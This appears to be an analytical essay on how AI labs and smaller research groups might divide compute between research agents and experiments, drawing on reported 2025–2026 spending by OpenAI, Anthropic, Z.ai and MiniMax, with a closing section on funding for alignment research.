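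As compute budgets grow, labs should run each agent for longer as well as run more agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula, fitted to the results of one research system, in which the best number of parallel agents rises with the square root of the compute budget. By this formula, a lab with four times the compute should run twice as many agents for twice as long. Newer models also get more out of one long attempt, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, so the best split may shift towards longer runs.

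Extra thinking can also save experiment time. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model then predicted results, set rules for stopping bad runs and read more of the literature. It reached the same result with 1.38 times less experiment time, but each run cost 53% more in total. The confidence interval for the 1.38 figure is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no saving in experiment time.

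Such a gain is worth the money only if the experiments are expensive enough. The extra thinking cost roughly $140 per run by Jaffe and Sherburn's figures, while 40 hours on one H100 cost $100, so saving 28% of that time isn't worth it. If the same experiments needed 100 chips, the saving would be about $2,750. The newer Opus 5.5 did about as well without the extra thinking and cost less, so upgrading the model was the better choice here.

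A lab can also buy more agents by using a cheaper model. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, Wang and colleagues could run eight ten-agent teams of the small Qwen model. Those teams scored 52.0 on the mathematical proof, and the Sol agents scored 47.9. At equal cost, the small model scored higher on four of eight tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found mixed results. For $100, workers using GPT-5.4 mini did better than GPT-5.5 workers at translating a program into another language, but worse at reducing clock cycles.

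All these contests had automatic scoring, which favours large numbers of cheap attempts. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that, for most language tasks, 10 to 100 times more compute per answer could make up for about ten times less training. Where answers were easy to check, up to a million times more compute per answer could make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training. If a person has to read every attempt, checking a hundred mediocre proposals can cost more than producing one good one.

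### Fewer agents that run faster

Speed avoids duplication, because an agent that works twice as fast does twice as much without having to coordinate with anyone new. If experiments keep up, progress is proportional to:

**speed × (number of agents)^λ**

Faster agents take more hardware each, so a lab has to give up some copies. Dean's forecast for 2027 and the MLCommons test of Nvidia's newest racks give three examples of the exchange:

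| Change from many slow agents | Gain in speed | Cut in number | Fewer, faster agents win if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's intermediate setting | 5.1 times | 5.9 times | 0.92 |
| Dean's fastest setting | 30 times | 440 times | 0.56 |
| MLCommons test, five requests at once | 5 times | 307 times | 0.28 |

Running agents moderately faster is worthwhile unless they duplicate almost none of each other's work. Running them at extreme speed on real hardware is worthwhile only if duplication is severe or a single urgent job holds up everything else.

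Better software can increase both the number of AI researchers and their speed. Davidson and Houlden mention Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold improvement might give a lab 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. Ignoring the greater capability, the lab would make 4,000 times the progress with no duplication, but only about 126 times with λ at 0.5.

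Faster thinking helps much less when agents have to wait for results. If an agent thinks for an hour and then waits nine hours for a training run, making it think five times as fast shortens the cycle from ten hours to 9.2. The lab would do better to have the agent think longer about which run to start.

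## What the costs mean for large and small budgets

METR, a nonprofit, gave each agent in its NanoGPT tests at most $10,000 for tokens and experiments over five days. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $10,000 every eight seconds.

The Anthropic figure comes from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. OpenAI planned to spend more, about $50 billion over the whole of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Both totals include the cost of serving customers, so only part of the money pays for research. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

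OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the company split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference. That implies about $8 billion for R&D. TechSpot puts OpenAI's R&D spending with Microsoft higher, at $10.59 billion, though that figure may cover more than chip time.

Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used those accounts to work out what each company spent on R&D compute in a year. The Z.ai figure leaves out hardware the company owns. The MiniMax figure may also be low, because another Epoch AI table gives almost the same amount for only nine months.

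| Organisation | Period | Compute spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2026 (planned) | about $50 billion | everything |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion | everything |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | training, research and internal use |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | R&D |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | R&D |
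| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | R&D |
| METR | 2026 | up to $10,000 | one five-day agent run, including experiments |

### Adding people to the split

The earlier formula for dividing compute between agents and experiments assumed that agents do all the research. Real labs also have staff, who supply labour without using inference compute. Suppose a lab has *H* human researchers, and its research chips could run *kC* agents if they ran nothing else. One agent here means enough inference to do one researcher's work. If labour and experiments combine with an elasticity of 1, then:

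**output = (H + skC)^a × ((1 − s)C)^(1 − a)**

As before, *s* is the agents' share of compute. The best share follows in three steps:

1. Moving a little compute to agents raises output in proportion to a × kC ÷ (H + skC).
2. Taking that compute from experiments lowers output in proportion to (1 − a) ÷ (1 − s).
3. At the best split the two are equal, which gives:

**s = a − (1 − a)H ÷ (kC), or zero if that is negative**

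Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the programme might be five times faster with ten times the compute. If a lab keeps the same staff and runs no agents, its output grows with compute to the power 1 − *a*. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, the guess corresponds to an *a* of 0.3. The table uses that value for a lab with 1,000 researchers.

| Agents the chips could run | Best share for agents | Agents the lab runs | Output compared with running no agents |
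|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | 0 | the same |
| 3,000 | 7% | 200 | 0.6% higher |
| 6,000 | 18% | 1,100 | 8% higher |
| 10,000 | 23% | 2,300 | 19% higher |
| 100,000 | 29% | 29,300 | 2.2 times |

If the chips could run fewer than about 2,300 agents, the lab should run none. Its people already supply so much labour, relative to its experiments, that the chips are more useful for running experiments. The lab should give agents 30% of any compute above that level.

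The number of agents therefore grows faster than the budget at first. Between the second and third rows, compute doubles and the number of agents rises from 200 to 1,100. Between the last two rows, compute grows tenfold and the number of agents grows about thirteenfold. With still larger budgets, the two grow at nearly the same rate.

The threshold may help explain why the share of OpenAI's research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Without people in the formula, only an implausibly high elasticity could produce such a jump. With 1,000 people in it, the best share of compute to give agents goes from 0.1% to 10% when the number of agents the chips could run rises by about 50%, from about 2,340 to 3,500.

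Agents also make a large budget more valuable. Without them, ten times the compute gives the lab five times the output, because the staff stays the same. With agents, going from the fourth row of the table to the fifth gives 9.2 times the output, because the lab can use compute to add labour and so avoids most of the diminishing returns of a fixed staff.

### Compute per researcher

The threshold depends on how much compute a lab has for each researcher, so a small organisation can be above it and a large one below. The same formula in terms of money is:

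**s = a − (1 − a) × (staff spending ÷ compute spending) × (cost of an agent ÷ cost of the researcher it replaces)**

In Epoch AI's standardized accounts for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. Anthropic's accounts don't give a comparable staff bill, but Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Even if all of them were researchers who cost METR's figure of $300,000 a year each, Anthropic would still have spent more than $7 on R&D compute for every dollar it spent on staff.

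| | R&D compute per dollar of staff | Agents' share if an agent costs as much as a researcher | Agents' share if an agent costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, 2025 | $2.50 | 2% | 16% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $3.00 | 6% | 18% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $7.50 | 21% | 25% |

Z.ai and MiniMax were close to the threshold in 2025, so a modest fall in the cost of agents would have greatly changed how many they should run. The same fall matters much less for Anthropic. These shares are rough, because the staff bills include people outside research and the compute includes final training runs.

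### Where the formula is too simple

Inference Magazine argues that a lab should run "zero copies" of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best people. That would be right if experiments were the only limit on research (*a* = 0 in the formula). If *a* is 0.3, a lab with enough chips should run thousands of agents even if they are no better than its staff.

Below the threshold, though, the formula's answer of zero agents is too strict. It treats people and agents as interchangeable, but agents are much better at some jobs than others. An agent that finds the bug holding up a week of experiments is worth the cost of its tokens at almost any lab. Labs should give their first few agents jobs like that, and use the formula only to decide whether to spend more compute on additional agents or on experiments.

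The formula also leaves out duplication, which would reduce the number of agents a large lab should run. It assumes a fixed staff, though a group with money can hire. OpenAI's agents cost at least $71 an hour at list prices. At that rate, an agent running nonstop costs about $626,000 a year, twice METR's salary figure. An outside group that can find a good researcher should therefore hire that person unless the agent does the work of more than two people.

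Nor does anyone know whether the elasticity is 1, and the table would look quite different at a much higher or lower value.

### What a dollar buys inside a lab and outside

Two organisations with the same budget can't necessarily run the same number of agents, because customers pay more for a model than its developer pays to run it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid $16.29 billion for services that cost the company $2.38 billion to run, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. Each dollar of sales cost about 15 cents to serve, which supports Dwarkesh's guess of a margin above 80%. Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance* also reports a gross margin of 85% for the third quarter.

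If that average applies to agents, Anthropic can run nearly seven of them for what an outsider pays for one. If one agent matches one researcher, the threshold is about $1.5 million of compute per researcher for an outsider who pays $626,000 a year per agent, and about $220,000 for Anthropic.

The advantage shrinks when the lab could have sold the capacity. Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeds its available compute, so an internal agent may displace a paying customer. For each dollar an outsider pays, Anthropic would then spend 15 cents on computing and lose 85 cents in profit, which adds up to the same cost. The lab would still need less cash than a university, which has to raise the full dollar.

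Large labs also pay less for chips by committing to them years ahead. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity on short terms, at much higher prices than in its multi-year contracts. Small groups usually have to rent on short terms, and Epoch AI estimated in May that hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% during 2026. In a shortage like the one Stewart describes, a lab with long-term contracts would keep its chips while others competed for the rest.

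The discount comes with a large risk. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of computing purchases and leases, and it can't cancel most of the big contracts. If demand fell, it would still owe much of that money, while a small group that rents by the hour could stop renting.

### Earlier access to better models

A lab that builds a model can use it before anyone else. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that this early access gives the lab time to work out methods suited to the model, and that a large inference budget then lets it use those methods at scale. If the results improve the next model, the advantage could compound.

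With Astra, OpenAI probably had this lead for about six weeks. Its staff began using the model in late July, if Willison's guess is right, and the company announced it to selected organisations on September 3. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October. At that pace, they would complete about 15% more tasks after six weeks. Models improve in jumps, so the gain from any one release could be much larger or smaller.

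A group that relies on open models (those with downloadable weights) waits longer. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If the lag were the same for AI research, a group using open models in October would have had roughly OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, instead of 46%.

Checking makes that gap more serious than it looks. If checking a task takes 5% of the time a person would need to do it, 100 gross AI workers save the labour of 41 people at the higher success rate and 18 at the lower. If checking takes 27% of the time, they save the labour of 19 people at the higher rate, but at the lower rate checking takes more labour than they save. For work that is slow to check, a model half a year old may not be worth using even if its tokens are free.

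The lead comes from experience as well as access to the model. Mink points out that people who have already learned how to assign tasks, preserve useful context and step in at the right moment keep that experience after the public release. Mink also notes that OpenAI's report gives no measurement of a lead over rivals, so the compounding is possible but unquantified.

### Experiments that can't shrink

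Some experiments produce no useful results below a certain size. If a convincing test costs $100,000, a group with $1 million can run ten, but a group with $90,000 can't run any. A group with $120,000 can run one if it spends no more than $20,000 on agents. Some such groups would spend far more than that on agents if they followed the smooth formula above.

This can happen inside a rich company too. At OpenAI, researchers apply to senior executives for computing credits. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that people who didn't work on language models often had requests refused, or got too little compute to validate their research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was neglecting long-term work. He said foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment, and included hundreds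 of projects that researchers had started themselves.

Both accounts could be true, since most of the compute can go to foundational research while some teams get almost none. A researcher's decision about whether to run agents depends on the team's own allocation. A three-person team with a small grant of credits inside a $500 billion company faces the same choice as a three-person university group, though it probably has better models and cheaper tokens.

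### What narrows the gap

Large budgets have a mixed record. According to Second Thoughts' 2026 *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, only five companies had been able to pay for a cutting-edge model, and three of them had little success to show for it. The piece attributes Meta's results to dysfunction and leadership changes, which more chips would not fix.

Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, less than half of OpenAI's reported $16 billion. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points on Epoch AI's overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, with Anthropic's model ahead on software engineering. Spending twice as much evidently gives a lab very little advantage by itself. But both labs are among the richest in the world, so their near-tie is poor evidence about how a group with a thousandth of the money would do.

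Followers can also save money by copying. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and a rival that already knew what to train could skip much of the rest. It might learn from published papers or rumours, or train on a leading model's output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

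If copying saved a great deal, followers should spend a much larger part of their R&D compute on final training. The evidence is weak:

| | Share of R&D compute spent on final training |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% |
| MiniMax, without its Hailuo video models | 12.2% |

MiniMax seems to fit the idea, but mainly because of one family of video models whose training cost is uncertain. Z.ai, also a follower, looks much like OpenAI. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion. The shares also don't show the absolute amounts. A follower that spends $200 million on research, most of it on experiments, may still be saving billions by letting others explore first.

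A group that only wants to use a model doesn't have to pay to develop it. Z.ai spent hundreds of millions of dollars on R&D compute, and anyone with enough chips can download and run its model. A very small group can usually do better by buying tokens from a company with enough customers to fill its servers, because a server running only a few agents wastes most of its capacity. Several companies can sell the same open model, so they have to compete on price.

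Research that needs few experiments benefits most. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics papers acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Greater willingness to disclose AI use may explain some of this sixfold rise in four months, but probably not all of it.

In the formula, such research has an *a* close to 1. With *a* at 0.9, a five-person group should start running agents once it can afford about half of one, or about $25,000 a year if a cheap agent costs $50,000. If the group could afford five agents, it should spend 80% of its compute on them. With *a* at 0.3, it shouldn't start until it can afford nearly twelve agents, or almost $600,000 a year.

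### What falling prices do

Falling prices increase the number of agents that large and small organisations can afford by the same factor. If two organisations spend the same share of their budgets on agents and pay the same price, the ratio of their headcounts equals the ratio of their budgets. An organisation with 1,000 times the money has 1,000 times the agents, whether an agent costs $71 an hour or $6.

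The effect is less simple when the calculation includes human staff. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 human researchers, and one has ten times the research compute of the other. Suppose also that agents come to cost a tenth as much to run, while the cost of experiments stays the same.

| | Smaller lab | Larger lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents before | 200 | 8,300 | 42 |
| Agents after | 8,300 | 89,300 | 11 |
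| People and agents before | 1,200 | 9,300 | 7.8 |
| People and agents after | 9,300 | 90,300 | 9.7 |

The two labs' agent counts move closer together, because the smaller lab was barely above the threshold before. But the gap in total labour widens, because the labs have equal human staff and cheap agents make that staff a smaller part of the total. Output rises with total labour here, so the larger lab's lead in output grows from 7.8 to 9.7 times, compared with five times if neither lab had agents.

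Cheaper tokens may not reduce a customer's bill. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index in which the average price fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. Meanwhile, Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months and set limits on its staff's AI use.

### Two views of where this leads

People who expect agents to concentrate research can cite a financial feedback loop as well as a technological one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes revenue as paying for the compute that keeps the loop going. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

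In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI doesn't treat this as a forecast. Two years of data can't establish such a trend, and the companies would have to keep finding the money to grow this fast.

People who expect agents to spread research more widely compare what a small group can do now with what it could do before. Anyone can now pay to run a hundred agents for an afternoon, which wasn't possible at any price a few years ago, and the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. A biologist who couldn't afford a programmer can have an agent write the analysis software, regardless of how large Anthropic's budget is.

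The two views are compatible. In the example with two labs, cutting the cost of agents to a tenth raises the smaller lab's output by 55% and the larger lab's by 94%. The smaller lab produces more than before, but its share of the total falls. Which matters more depends on the kind of research. A group that wants to prove a theorem or test a public model benefits from the 55% increase and loses little if another lab gains more. For a group trying to build the best model before its rivals do, the larger lab's 94% increase matters more.

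For experiment-heavy AI research, the case that work will concentrate in the largest labs seems stronger. These labs have more chips per researcher, cheaper tokens and newer models, and each advantage adds to the others. The case is weakest where a good idea is easy to copy and cheap to test.

### Alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, happens both inside and outside the large labs. Many people who worry about automated AI research hope that agents will speed up this work too. OpenAI wrote in September that an automated researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, but that it couldn't assume safety would keep pace with capabilities. Fortune's coverage of the announcement (2026) reports similar doubts.

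If agents were equally good at both kinds of research, they would not change the balance each lab's managers had set. But they may well be less useful for alignment, because agents do best when a program can score their results, and it is hard to write a program that scores whether a model is honest.

The time OpenAI's staff spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase among the company's major research areas. The increase came from both new hires and existing staff who changed focus. The percentage doesn't show how large the effort is, and some of the growth may be repair work after the security failures in July.

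Figures for compute are even scarcer. Anthropic's filing combines alignment with all its other research. The only information OpenAI has given covers July 20 to August 6, when it was tightening its security. During that period, most of the chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models were used to test safety and security improvements. The period was unusual because OpenAI had sharply reduced such training overall.

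Limits on capabilities research don't automatically free chips for alignment. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, teams moved most of the affected compute to other models. OpenAI concluded that restricted compute will naturally be put to other uses, and suggested that people debating whether to slow AI should consider where that compute ought to go. A lab that wants the chips used for alignment research would need to assign them to it.

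Budgets outside the labs are much smaller. Suppose a nonprofit has ten researchers and $1 million a year for compute. At $6 an hour per agent, it could afford about 20 agents. If its research depends on experiments as heavily as Gemini's seems to, it falls just below the formula's threshold and should spend nearly everything on experiments. If its work is mostly reasoning and reading, with *a* at 0.8, it should spend 70% of the money on 14 agents. At $71 an hour, it could afford fewer than two agents and should rely on its staff in both cases.

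Ten median researchers at OpenAI use about $6.2 million worth of agents a year at list prices. If OpenAI's serving costs are as low relative to its list prices as Anthropic's are, that usage costs the company about $940,000. The nonprofit's entire compute budget would therefore cover only the agents for ten such researchers, and only if it could buy tokens at cost. A lab could sell to it at cost and lose only the sales it might have made to someone else.

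The nonprofit can already afford some alignment experiments. Anthropic's nine automated alignment researchers cost about $18,000, including their experiments, so $1 million would pay for more than fifty such projects. But the method those agents found did not carry over to Anthropic's production models. Only Anthropic could run that test, so an outside group could have paid for the same discovery without ever learning of this failure.

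To answer questions like that, an outside group needs a company's permission more than it needs tokens. METR could assess Anthropic's progress only because the company gave it access to its records. Other outside researchers can't build on the evidence that Anthropic redacted, whatever their budgets.
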